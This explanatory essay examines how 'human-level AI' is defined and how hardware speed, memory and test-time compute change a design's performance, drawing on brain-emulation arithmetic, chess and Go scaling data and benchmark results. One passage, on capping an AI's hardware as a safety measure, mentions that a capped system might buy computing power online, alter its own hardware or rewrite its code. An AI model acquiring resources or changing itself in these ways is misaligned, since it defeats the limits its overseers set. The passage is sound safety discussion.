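# What "human-level" AI means, and whether inferior hardware can hold back a human-level design

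## What does "human-level" mean, and why is it unclear?

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that can do roughly what people can do. Researchers have treated it as a long-term goal since the 1950s, and forecasters now ask experts what year it will arrive. The phrase has no agreed definition. Some writers use it to describe how well a system reasons, while others use it to describe how much work the system gets done in a given time and at a given price.

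Suppose a program reasons exactly as a competent engineer does, taking the same steps, making the same occasional mistakes and producing the same drawings. But it runs on a slow computer, so a job that takes the engineer one eight-hour day takes the program a year of running day and night, or 8,760 hours. That makes it about 1,100 times slower. Someone rating its reasoning will call it human-level, because its drawings are the same as the engineer's. Someone who needs a bridge designed will disagree, because the program takes too long. Both know all the facts about the program, but the first is rating its design and the second its performance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats this kind of result, where the same system passes or fails depending on the test, as a worse fault in a definition than immaturity.

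### Design, hardware and compute

A system's design, also called its algorithms or software, is the procedure by which it turns inputs into outputs, including whatever it has learned. Its hardware is the physical machine that runs the design. Machines differ in speed, memory, energy use and how fast their parts can exchange data. If the engineer program is moved to a computer 1,100 times as fast, its performance changes greatly but its design stays the same.

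Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained why a design can be considered separately from the hardware that runs it. A digital computer moves through a series of definite states by following a table of instructions held in its memory. With the right table, it can imitate any other machine that moves through definite states, so a new task requires a new program but not a new machine. Turing added that the imitating computer needs enough storage and speed. His example of a slow machine was the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century but never completed. It was equivalent in principle to the electronic computers of 1950, but Turing estimated that it would have run about 100 times more slowly than the computer at Manchester, which was itself one of the slower ones.

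Compute is the amount of calculation that a job takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single step of arithmetic such as one addition or one multiplication. A machine's speed is then a number of FLOP per second (FLOP/s). If calculation is the only thing that limits a program, then

time taken = compute the job needs ÷ speed of the machine.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the engineer's day of work needs 10¹⁸ FLOP. A machine that performs 3.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s would take about a year to do it. To finish in eight hours, it would need to perform about 3.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

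Most current AI systems also need compute for two separate things, training and running. In training, which happens once and at great expense, the developer gives the model examples or problems and adjusts its internal numbers until it does well. Running the model, which specialists call inference, means using the finished model on a task. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike, who was then co-leading a research team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that large training runs usually take a few months. He added that once a system exists, getting more of it means buying more GPUs, the chips that most AI systems run on. The engineer program is slow at running, and how long the client waits doesn't depend on how long its training took.

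### From research aim to forecasting milestone

Turing's paper already contains both ways of rating a machine. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then asked whether a particular computer could play the game well with adequate storage, a suitable increase in speed and an appropriate program. That question is about the design, since it assumes the hardware is as good as it needs to be. His forecast, however, specified an amount of storage and a time limit. He believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. That was some 6,000 times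 the storage of the Manchester machine, which held about 165,000 binary digits. The time limit makes speed matter too, because a machine that reasoned perfectly but took a year over each reply would lose.

Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, set out to make machines solve problems "now reserved for humans". They granted that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of those computers. McCarthy held a similar opinion for decades. In *What is artificial intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for lay readers, he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, if only people had known how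 to program them, though he noted that others thought the field needed much faster computers as well as new ideas. If he was right, the lack of a design had held back human-level AI more than the hardware had.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2018 that human-level performance and human-level intelligence had been the clear inspiration when AI began, and he thought this goal had drawn most researchers into the field for its first sixty years. He did not distinguish between performance and intelligence. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy complained that slow progress and the demand for usable products had led many people to redefine AI so that humans kept parts of the task that a human-level program would have to do itself.

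Much of the discussion has since moved to another term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI with broad cognitive ability and which writers usually define by comparison with people. The definitions differ in how they treat speed, the issue that the engineer program raises. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several of them. Gubrud's, from 1997, requires systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", so the engineer program would not meet it. OpenAI's requires highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which only implies that speed counts, since slow work is seldom worth much. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) objects to using AGI and human-level AI as synonyms, arguing that people are not themselves general intelligences.

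To predict when human-level AI would arrive, forecasters had to define it. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Müller and Bostrom used the term "high-level machine intelligence" for systems that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts (2014, last updated 2022), a research group that studies the future of AI, reports a stricter definition from its later expert surveys, which requires unaided machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Müller and Bostrom's definition doesn't mention cost.

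### Architecture or productivity

The same confusion arose in July 2023, when OpenAI announced that Leike's team would try to build a roughly human-level automated researcher and use it to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their designers intend. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, asked how OpenAI would ensure that the system was human-level "and no more". Zvi Mowshowitz, who covered the argument in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, agreed that human level was a rather narrow target.

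Whether the target is narrow depends on what "human level" means. It may refer to architecture, meaning that the system thinks in much the way a human researcher does. Such a system could produce far more than a researcher, because it might run faster and would not need to stop. Or it may refer to productivity, meaning that the system's speed, memory and long hours together add up to about one researcher's output, regardless of how it works inside. A program that thinks at exactly human speed can work 168 hours a week, against 40 for an employee, so it does more than four times as much work. To match one person's output, it would have to think more slowly or less well than a person. The engineer program is the reverse case, because it reasons like a person but produces a tiny fraction of a person's output. People who say "human level" without specifying which they mean often have both meanings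 in mind.

An architecture can be human-level without resembling the human one. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) separates human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which performs as well as ours by whatever means. The engineer program copies the engineer's steps, but a program that produced equally good drawings by a very different method would have just as strong a claim to a human-level design.

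### What else the phrase leaves open

In *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, Grace (2014) doubted that she could make the term "human-level" clear and offered instead to explain how it is unclear. AI Impacts groups the ambiguities into five categories.

It is unclear whether an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year counts as human-level. Grace (2015) argued in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that people often picture human-level AI at any cost and human-level AI at human cost as arriving together, apparently because they don't distinguish between the two. AI Impacts mentions speed alongside cost, but a slow system can be cheap to run. Suppose the engineer program takes a year to do a day's work on a computer drawing 100 watts. It would use 876 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost about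 $130 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. That may well be less than the engineer's pay for the day, but the program would be too slow to meet most deadlines.

It is also unclear which human characteristics count. Hardly anyone requires a human-level machine to look human, and Turing kept the players in his game out of sight for that reason. AI Impacts says that a common requirement is a person's economically valuable skills, though people sometimes mean something much narrower, such as the ability to do AI research. Grace asked whether purely mental tasks are enough and, if so, whether they include daydreaming. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) covers only core cognitive abilities and leaves out motor skills and touch. By that standard, the engineer program's inability to walk around a building site would not count against it.

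It is unclear how closely an AI must match human work to count as human-level. AI Impacts imagines an AI that replaces every hairdresser by giving very cheap haircuts that are slightly worse in some respects. If this AI isn't human-level, machines could take over every job without human-level AI ever existing. If it is, the standard seems to be only that buyers prefer what the machine offers, which is already true of many machines. Grace adds that almost everyone once worked in farming, so if the test is replacing most workers, tractors and harvesters passed it long ago. A microscope can also be worth more to a company than an employee, yet nobody would call it superhuman. These examples suggest that the labour market should not be the only measure, and that a definition must also specify the work and how well it must be done.

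It is also unclear how much of human behaviour the system must cover. Some diners will always prefer a human waiter, but AI Impacts thinks it would be too demanding to withhold the label for that reason. Experts taking the surveys are told to ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is itself an advantage, as it is for a jury member. Requiring a machine to match people at every task also has an odd consequence, because the first machine to do so will be far better than people at many of them.

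The last of the five points is how available the AI must be. A definition could require that someone has built it, or that it is on sale in some quantity and within some price range. Turing said explicitly that he was asking about "imaginable computers", not the ones that worked at the time. In the surveys, too, experts are told to consider feasibility, not adoption. If no existing machine can run a design at a useful speed, the availability requirement determines whether human-level AI has arrived or is still to come.

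### What a claim has to specify

One possible response is to give the phrase up. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ so much in culture, education and access to tools that "performs at the level of a human" has no well-defined reference point, and concludes that the phrase expresses a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition. That is a good objection to the bare phrase. It has much less force against a claim that names its terms, and for an employer or a forecaster a sociological comparison may be exactly what is wanted. Four terms need fixing:

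- the tasks, and the standard of work on them
- the people with whom one compares the system
- the hardware it runs on and the time it may take
- the price at which it has to do the work

Turing's 1950 forecast specified most of these conditions, though not a cost. The task was typed conversation good enough to mislead an average interrogator at a stated rate, and the comparison was with a person playing the same game. The machine would have about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, and the test would last five minutes. Specifying the same conditions also resolves the dispute over the engineer program. Compared with a competent engineer doing desk work, the program is human-level if it is allowed a year for each day's job and there is no limit on cost, but not if it has only a day on the same computer.

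## Can a design as good as the human one perform worse because of its hardware?

It can, because a system's performance depends on more than its design, as the case of the engineer program shows. Performance is a function of at least four things:

performance = P(design, hardware, time allowed, task).

Here P is a score for the work, such as the share of exam questions a system answers correctly or the share of trips it drives without a crash. The system is human-level at the task if it scores at least as high as the people in the comparison. The same design can score well or badly depending on the hardware, the time and the task, so it has a level only once those three are fixed.

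In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian give a more exact version. They write V(l, M, E) for the value of running program l on machine M in environment E. The program and machine together determine what the system does at each moment, which may be nothing if it is still calculating. Its actions change the environment, and the value is the score that a utility function gives the resulting history. The utility function also accounts for deadlines. With a fixed deadline, for example, nothing the system does afterwards affects its score.

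An output is computable if some program eventually produces it, but it is feasible on a particular machine only if some program for that machine produces it at the right moment. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that would choose the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. In a tournament, it would run out of time and lose.

### A brain emulation on a slow computer

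The clearest case is a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical program that reproduces a particular brain's processing closely enough to behave like that brain. A critic could doubt that the engineer program reasoned as well as a person, but would have less reason to doubt this of an emulation, because its design is copied from a person's brain.

Suppose the emulation needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run as fast as the original brain, but its computer performs only 10¹² FLOP/s. The first figure is a round number from a very wide range of published estimates. The emulation then runs at a thousandth of the brain's speed, so an eight-hour job takes 8,000 hours, or about 333 days.

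The emulation can pass any three-hour law exam that the original person could pass, if the examiners give it 125 days. But it can't drive a car, because the person takes one second to notice a pedestrian and brake, while the emulation takes 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. A car moving at 50 kilometres an hour would travel almost 14 kilometres in that time.

| Computer | Task | Time allowed | Does the emulation match the person? |
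|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Eight-hour desk job | One day | Yes |
| 10¹² FLOP/s | Eight-hour desk job | One day | No |
| 10¹² FLOP/s | Eight-hour desk job | One year | Yes |
| 10¹² FLOP/s | Braking for a pedestrian | One second | No |
| 10¹² FLOP/s | Braking in a simulator slowed 1,000 times | 1,000 seconds | Yes |

The design is the same in every row. The simulator results show that the emulation still has the skill to drive, and that it fails on the road because real traffic doesn't slow down for it. Russell and Subramanian mention slowing the whole environment as an alternative to speeding up the machine, but consider it less realistic.

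In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) briefly considered a similar case. He wrote that people might make a human equivalent out of weaker hardware if they would settle for an artificial being that was "literally slow". He called this far-fetched because he expected the software to take many false starts, so that by the time it worked, computers would already be substantially more powerful than brains. That is a reason to think nobody will ever need to run a slow emulation, but it doesn't suggest that one would perform any better than the table shows.

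### Which shortfalls only cause delay?

Hardware can fall short in serial speed, parallel capacity, memory or communication. Most shortfalls only delay an answer, but some prevent the system from reaching one however long it runs.

Serial speed is how fast a machine carries out steps that must follow one another. If it is low, the machine carries out the same steps and reaches the same answer later. Parallel capacity is the number of steps a machine can carry out at once. A machine with too few processors can take the steps in turn, so this too only causes delay.

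An emulation is more likely to be held back by too little parallel capacity than by slow components. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post that summarises a chapter of Bostrom's book, reports his view that digital components could be ten million times faster than neurons and could communicate about two million times faster. The brain makes up for its slow neurons by having billions of them work at the same time. If a computer emulates the brain slowly, that is because a few fast processors have to take turns doing this work.

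The obvious remedy is to buy more processors, but that works only for the part of the job that they can share. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, explains the limit with Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing. If a fraction f of the work can run in parallel, then n processors finish it faster than one processor by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n).

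Suppose the slow emulation runs on one processor, its owner buys 999 more, and 99 per cent of the work can run in parallel. The formula gives a speedup of about 91 instead of 1,000, so the eight-hour job now takes about 88 hours. More processors could never bring it below 80 hours, because 1 per cent of the original 8,000 hours has to run in sequence. Sotala adds that extra processors might also help a mind by letting it take more into account at once, as a larger working memory would.

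Too little memory can be a harder limit. A computer that is short of fast memory can keep part of the program on disk and fetch it when needed, which again only takes longer. But if the emulation has to track 10¹⁴ bits and the computer can store only 10¹³ in total, more time doesn't help. A computer with b bits of storage has at most 2ᵇ states, so it can't distinguish all the situations that the emulation needs to. The owner has to add storage or simplify the emulation until it fits, and simplifying it produces a different and probably worse design.

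The effect of slow communication depends on whether the information can wait. Processors that exchange data slowly spend much of their time idle, and a system with a narrow connection to the outside world takes longer to deliver its results. People have the second problem, according to *machine learning futures 6* (2016), an essay comparing human and machine intelligence. Our brains compute far more than we can communicate, so conclusions pile up in our heads, whereas computers can send out results about as fast as they produce them. In cases like these, the information arrives late but complete. But if a live camera feed produces more data than the connection can carry and the excess can't be stored, the computer never receives part of the scene, and later calculation can't recover it.

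Slow hardware can also look like poor reasoning. Programs known as anytime algorithms improve their answer for as long as they run and can stop whenever they have to. Given a deadline, such a program answers on time even on a slow machine, but its answer is worse than it would be on a fast one, and someone who saw only the answer might blame the design.

### Slower, fewer or less capable

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence: speed, collective and quality. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than people at the tasks they can do. Each form has a counterpart below human level, and bad hardware causes some of these more directly than others.

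The slow emulation is the counterpart of the speed form. Running many copies of it would make up for its low output but wouldn't make it fit for urgent work. If its owner ran 1,000 copies on 1,000 similar computers, together they would finish 1,000 eight-hour jobs every 333 days, or about three a day, which is more than one employee does. But each client would still wait 333 days. *Superintelligence 5* makes a similar comparison. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times as fast, but ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit faster than one.

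A group can also fall below human level in the collective sense if it has too few members or poor contact between them. If the owner could afford only 100 of those computers, the copies would finish about two jobs a week, fewer than one full-time employee would.

Slow hardware alone doesn't lower quality. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He evidently doubted it, but suggested that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the mind first. If he is right, there is no reason to think that running a human mind slowly would reduce it to a dog's level. A slow emulation of a human mind may need months to follow a proof, but no dog could follow it at all. Hardware lowers quality when it forces a change in the design, such as when the owner has to simplify the emulation to fit the available storage.

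The distinction between speed and quality is less clear if time is unlimited, because a person with a pencil and enough paper could work through the steps of any computer program by hand, including one far more capable than any person. Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence doesn't have this problem because it concerns what people can do in practice, which implies a time limit.

### Can anyone rate a design apart from its machine?

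The argument so far depends on being able to judge a design as good as the human one before choosing a machine for it. Russell and Subramanian give a serious reason to doubt that this is possible. They suggest that AI researchers should aim for bounded optimality, which means finding the program l with the highest value V(l, M, E) among all the programs that a given machine M can run, for a given set of environments E. The best program may be different for a different machine.

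In one of their numerical examples, a system can use any of three procedures. Procedure A takes 2 seconds and earns an expected reward of 0.2, B takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and C takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. If the deadline is 4 seconds, only A finishes in time, so A is the best procedure and C is worthless. On a machine twice as fast, C takes 3.5 seconds and becomes the best. Which procedure is better designed therefore depends on the machine that will run it.

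The brain's methods likewise suit its hardware, which is an enormous number of slow neurons. Sotala points out that these methods evolved under biological constraints, which may be very different from the constraints on running efficiently on a computer. An AI that used other methods might need far less compute than an emulation does. *machine learning futures 6* goes further and claims that our limited ability to communicate dominates the nature of human intelligence. On this view, the emulation may be a very bad program for a computer that performs 10¹² FLOP/s, even though it is a good one for a brain. Some other program might do the eight-hour job on that computer in a day. If so, we could blame the emulation's failure on an unsuitable design as reasonably as on slow hardware.

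At the other extreme is a definition that leaves the machine out altogether. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure for an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so simpler environments count for more. Nothing in the formula stands for the agent's hardware or for the time it spends calculating. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes the consequence, which is that two agents that act identically get the same score even if one needs infinitely more computation to choose its actions. The slow emulation would get the same score as the fast one.

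Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if limited computing power is an unavoidable part of reality, there is no need to include it in the definition. If someone instead discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they argue, it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency, meaning the amount of intelligence per unit of compute, as a separate quality and a key goal of AI research.

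The rat is a good argument against dividing intelligence by brain size, but a weaker one for ignoring time, since the imagined rat presumably solves its problems as quickly as a person would. The highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible future before each action. No computer can run it, because its calculations include quantities that no program can compute. Legg and Hutter also observe that dealing with a problem "in the very long run" might take little intelligence, since trying a vast number of solutions could eventually work. Their measure penalises an agent that needs many attempts in the world before it learns, but not one that runs through all the possibilities internally before acting, however long that takes.

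Some definitions of intelligence include the limits that Legg and Hutter reject. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes the ability to adapt as making full use of the available knowledge and resources, and says this doesn't guarantee success. By that standard, the emulation could fail at its job and still count as intelligent, but only if it made good use of its slow computer, so Russell and Subramanian's objection applies again.

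Their objection rules out a single ranking of designs that holds on every machine. But the claim that bad hardware can hold back a human-level design doesn't depend on such a ranking. It concerns how one design performs on two machines, and the emulation does worse on the slower one. The claim does require a reference machine on which the design counts as human-level. For an emulation, the natural choice is a computer that runs it at the speed of the original brain. Specifying the machine also avoids the weakness of untimed tests, which a flawless but impossibly slow program would pass. The emulation needs a computer 1,000 times as fast as the one it has, while the perfect chess program may need one 10⁵⁰ times as fast.

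Russell and Subramanian offer a weaker standard of their own that works similarly. They consider a program "along the right lines" if, on a machine k times as fast or with k times the memory, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. This would satisfy them unless k were enormous, but they give no figure. The emulation meets this standard with k = 1,000 if no program for the slow computer could outperform a person, and nobody knows whether one could. They also speculate that designs that are good in this weaker sense would stay good across fairly wide changes in speed and memory, if the machine is neither very small nor very powerful. If so, moderate differences in hardware would rarely change which design counts as better.

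### Emulations and trained models

When a brain is first copied, the emulation's design is independent of its hardware, because the design existed in the brain before anyone chose a computer to run it. The design then comes to depend more on the hardware, because it includes what the system has learned, and the slow emulation learns slowly. In a calendar year, or 8,760 hours, it has less than nine hours of experience, while the person it copies has a year of practice. The difference in hardware has then led to a difference in design. Moving the emulation to a fast computer would restore its speed at once, but it would still have to catch up on what it had missed.

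This effect is present from the start in systems that learn everything they know through training. Russell and Subramanian describe a learning scheme in which the system learns one procedure for each running time its machine can accommodate. If the procedures are neural networks, the longest running time corresponds to the largest network that fits in the machine. A smaller machine therefore limits the system to a smaller network, and the best network of that size may recommend worse actions than a larger one would. Too little training compute can have a similar effect, because a developer may have to stop training before the model has learned all it could.

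Weak hardware can therefore hold back a trained model in two ways. During training it can leave the developer with a worse model, and afterwards it can make the finished model run slowly. Only the second is a case of a good design on bad hardware. Moving the finished model to a much faster computer with more memory can show which has happened. If the model then matches people, the old computer was holding it back. If it gives the same poor answers sooner, the fault is in the design, even if a shortage of hardware during training caused that fault. Once training is over, a model can be separated from its machine as easily as an emulation can from its computer. But nobody can tell from the finished model how good it would have been if its developer had owned better machines.

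A low test score doesn't show its cause. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* criticizes benchmarks because a score combines a system's capacity with whatever material it encountered in training, so either could explain a failure. Hardware is another possible explanation, but one that can be checked by changing the computer.

### Holding an AI back on purpose

If weak hardware can keep a human-level design below human performance, someone might also use it deliberately to keep a more capable system near human level. Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed this as a safety measure in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). They would cap the number of operations per second at what a human brain performs and limit working memory to two or three pointers to items in long-term storage. The system would pause before processing an image and take longer over complicated choices,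 as people do. Trazzi and Yampolskiy considered it unsafe to give the system even enough storage for an offline copy of Wikipedia, because permanent access to that much knowledge could make it superintelligent in quality.

They also thought hardware limits alone would not be enough. A system held to human speed might still think better than any person, because evolution didn't necessarily give the brain the most efficient methods and an AI might achieve more with the same number of operations. It might also buy computing power online or alter its own hardware. They therefore added restrictions on the software, such as building in some human biases and preventing the system from rewriting its own code. The proposal covered only AI that imitates the brain with neural networks, since it would be hard to choose suitable limits for a system that worked very differently. They admitted that a system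 so heavily restricted might not be generally intelligent.

Their doubts about hardware limits follow from the performance function, because a cap limits the hardware but not the design. Under a limit of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the emulation could run no faster than the original person. Under the same limit, an equally capable design that needed only 10¹² FLOP/s could run 1,000 times as fast as a person, or as 1,000 copies at human speed.

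## How much does hardware change the performance of the same program?

A faster machine can turn a chess or Go program from a good amateur into a player stronger than any human champion. Researchers have measured this effect by running the same program on different hardware or by varying how much it may calculate before each move. The two methods are roughly equivalent when the time per move is fixed, because faster hardware lets the program calculate more in that time.

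### Chess on old home computers

Chess players and chess programs have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. Someone rated d points above an opponent can expect an average score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players expect 50 per cent each, and a lead of 230 points gives 79 per cent. Human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2882, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

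In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke estimated how well a modern chess program, Stockfish 8, would have played on the computers of earlier decades. Hippke ran it on a modern machine but limited the number of positions it could examine, to imitate a slower processor. By this estimate, Stockfish 8 running on a 1994 desktop computer would have matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A 2021 follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used speeds recorded for Stockfish on real processors and moved the date to 1997.

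In 1997, Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 purpose-built chess chips. A home computer running Stockfish 8 could have played at his level that year. The programs people ran on home computers didn't reach that level until about 2006, so for roughly nine years it was the design of those programs that held home computers back. The dates are approximate, because Hippke's matching of program speeds to years could be off by a factor of a few.

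The follow-up also gives Stockfish 8's rating each time Hippke halved its compute. The table below shows every fourth halving, so each row has a sixteenth of the compute of the row above.

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

The first sixteenfold cut in compute lowers the program's rating by 97 points, the second by a further 403 and the third by a further 899. Its rating equals Kasparov's at about 90,000 positions per move, a two-hundredth of the full amount. At the top of the range, doubling the compute adds only 14 points, so the faster copy scores about 52 per cent against the slower one. At the bottom, doubling adds 335 points and the faster copy scores about 87 per cent. The curve differs between programs. The gain from doubling fell below 70 points at about 4 million positions per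 move for Houdini 3 and at about 1 million for Stockfish 8.

Hippke's method probably exaggerates these losses, because it matches Stockfish against slower copies of itself. A third post, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), reports that Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 are 631 points apart when the developers test versions against each other, but only 379 points apart on a rating list that includes many other programs. If the slowed copies were stronger than Hippke's ratings suggest, Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov before 1997.

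The same post reverses the experiment by putting an old program on newer hardware. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home computers became about 8 times as fast over those years, which was enough to close half of the 379-point gap. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, Stockfish 3 would be "along the right lines" only if k could be 32 or more. Hippke tested only fast games, of 30 seconds or less, but expected slower games to give similar results.

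Stockfish gained only a few rating points from more memory. Memory matters more for programs built on neural networks, and an older machine might not be able to run a large network at all. Hippke found that one of these programs, Leela Chess Zero, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on slow hardware.

### AlphaGo on one machine and on many

Hippke imitated slow hardware, but the developers of AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go, varied the actual hardware. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo chooses a move. One neural network proposes promising moves and another estimates who is winning. The program uses both to explore thousands of possible continuations, then plays the move it has explored most. The networks run on GPUs, so with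 fewer GPUs the program explores less before it has to move.

At two seconds per move, AlphaGo earned these ratings:

| GPUs | Other processors (CPUs) | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2937 |
| 112 | 764 | 3079 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3168 |

The first four rows are for a single machine, and the rest are for a version that ran on many machines. Going from one GPU to eight (three doublings) added 709 points, while going from eight to 280 (about five more) added 278. The steps are uneven, partly because the larger systems also differed in how many lines of search they ran at once.

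Fan Hui, the European champion, had a rating of 2908 on the same scale. The eight-GPU machine therefore played at about his level, while the distributed version, with 176 GPUs, would be expected to score 79 per cent against him. The distributed version beat him by five games to none in their formal match in October 2015, and won 77 per cent of its games against the single-machine version.

The design still mattered a great deal. On one GPU, AlphaGo rated about 250 points above Crazy Stone, which ran on 32 CPUs and was the best of the other programs in the tournament.

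Silver and colleagues also found a case where the better design depended on the hardware. They tried a version of the move-proposing network that predicted 57.0 per cent of expert moves instead of 55.4, but took 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5. When the two networks played the moves they rated highest, without search, the slower one won 69 per cent of the games. When each guided AlphaGo's search, the slower one won 5 per cent, because the search could use it on far fewer positions. Russell and Subramanian's example of the three procedures suggests that a fast enough machine might have reversed that result.

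### Letting a language model work longer

A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it can write out its reasoning before it answers. Test-time compute is the compute it uses while doing this. A developer can increase it by letting the model reason for longer, or by sampling many answers and choosing among them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the faster a machine produces tokens, the more reasoning the model can do in the same time.

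An early demonstration came in December 2024, when OpenAI let the organisation ARC Prize test a preview of its o3 model. The test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles that most people find easy but that a model can't solve by recalling examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two settings on 100 puzzles:

- At the low setting, o3 sampled 6 answers per puzzle and solved 75.7 per cent, taking 1.3 minutes each.
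- At the high setting, it sampled 1,024 answers, used about 172 times as much compute and solved 87.5 per cent, taking 13.8 minutes each.

The extra compute roughly halved the share of puzzles that o3 failed. But a 172-fold increase is more than seven doublings, and each doubling added only about 1.6 percentage points to o3's score on average. The time per puzzle rose only about tenfold, presumably because OpenAI's machines generated many of the answers at once. On a separate set of 400 public puzzles, o3 still failed about 9 per cent at the high setting, including some that people find straightforward.

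ARC Prize credited the new design for these scores, arguing that giving more compute to GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, could not have produced them. The test couldn't fully separate the effect of the design from other influences, because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75 per cent of the benchmark's public training puzzles. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was different from the preview.

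Mathematics provides a much harder and more recent test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that no one had settled by August of that year. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures within those limits, and the other four models settled none.

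Epoch AI then let Astra try again, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra settled 5 problems. Total spending was over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run, so Astra settled 2.5 times as many problems for roughly 11 times the money. Solutions to the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so the standard $300 budget would have cut all of them off.

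The extra money helped with some problems more than others. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom report that Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, and two others in one attempt out of three. It failed in all 172 attempts on 56 of the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that "spending more finds more", but warn that the attempts weren't systematic, since the budgets and the software setup varied. Their comparison is therefore weaker evidence about compute than Hippke's or AlphaGo's.

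The 172 failures also do not prove that AI can't solve the remaining problems. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of those solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

### The software around the model

A test score also depends on the harness, the software that passes information to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3, a later ARC Prize test, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize reported on the same day in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

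ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that earlier work remains usable. The scores varied with the reasoning effort that ARC Prize requested:

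| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

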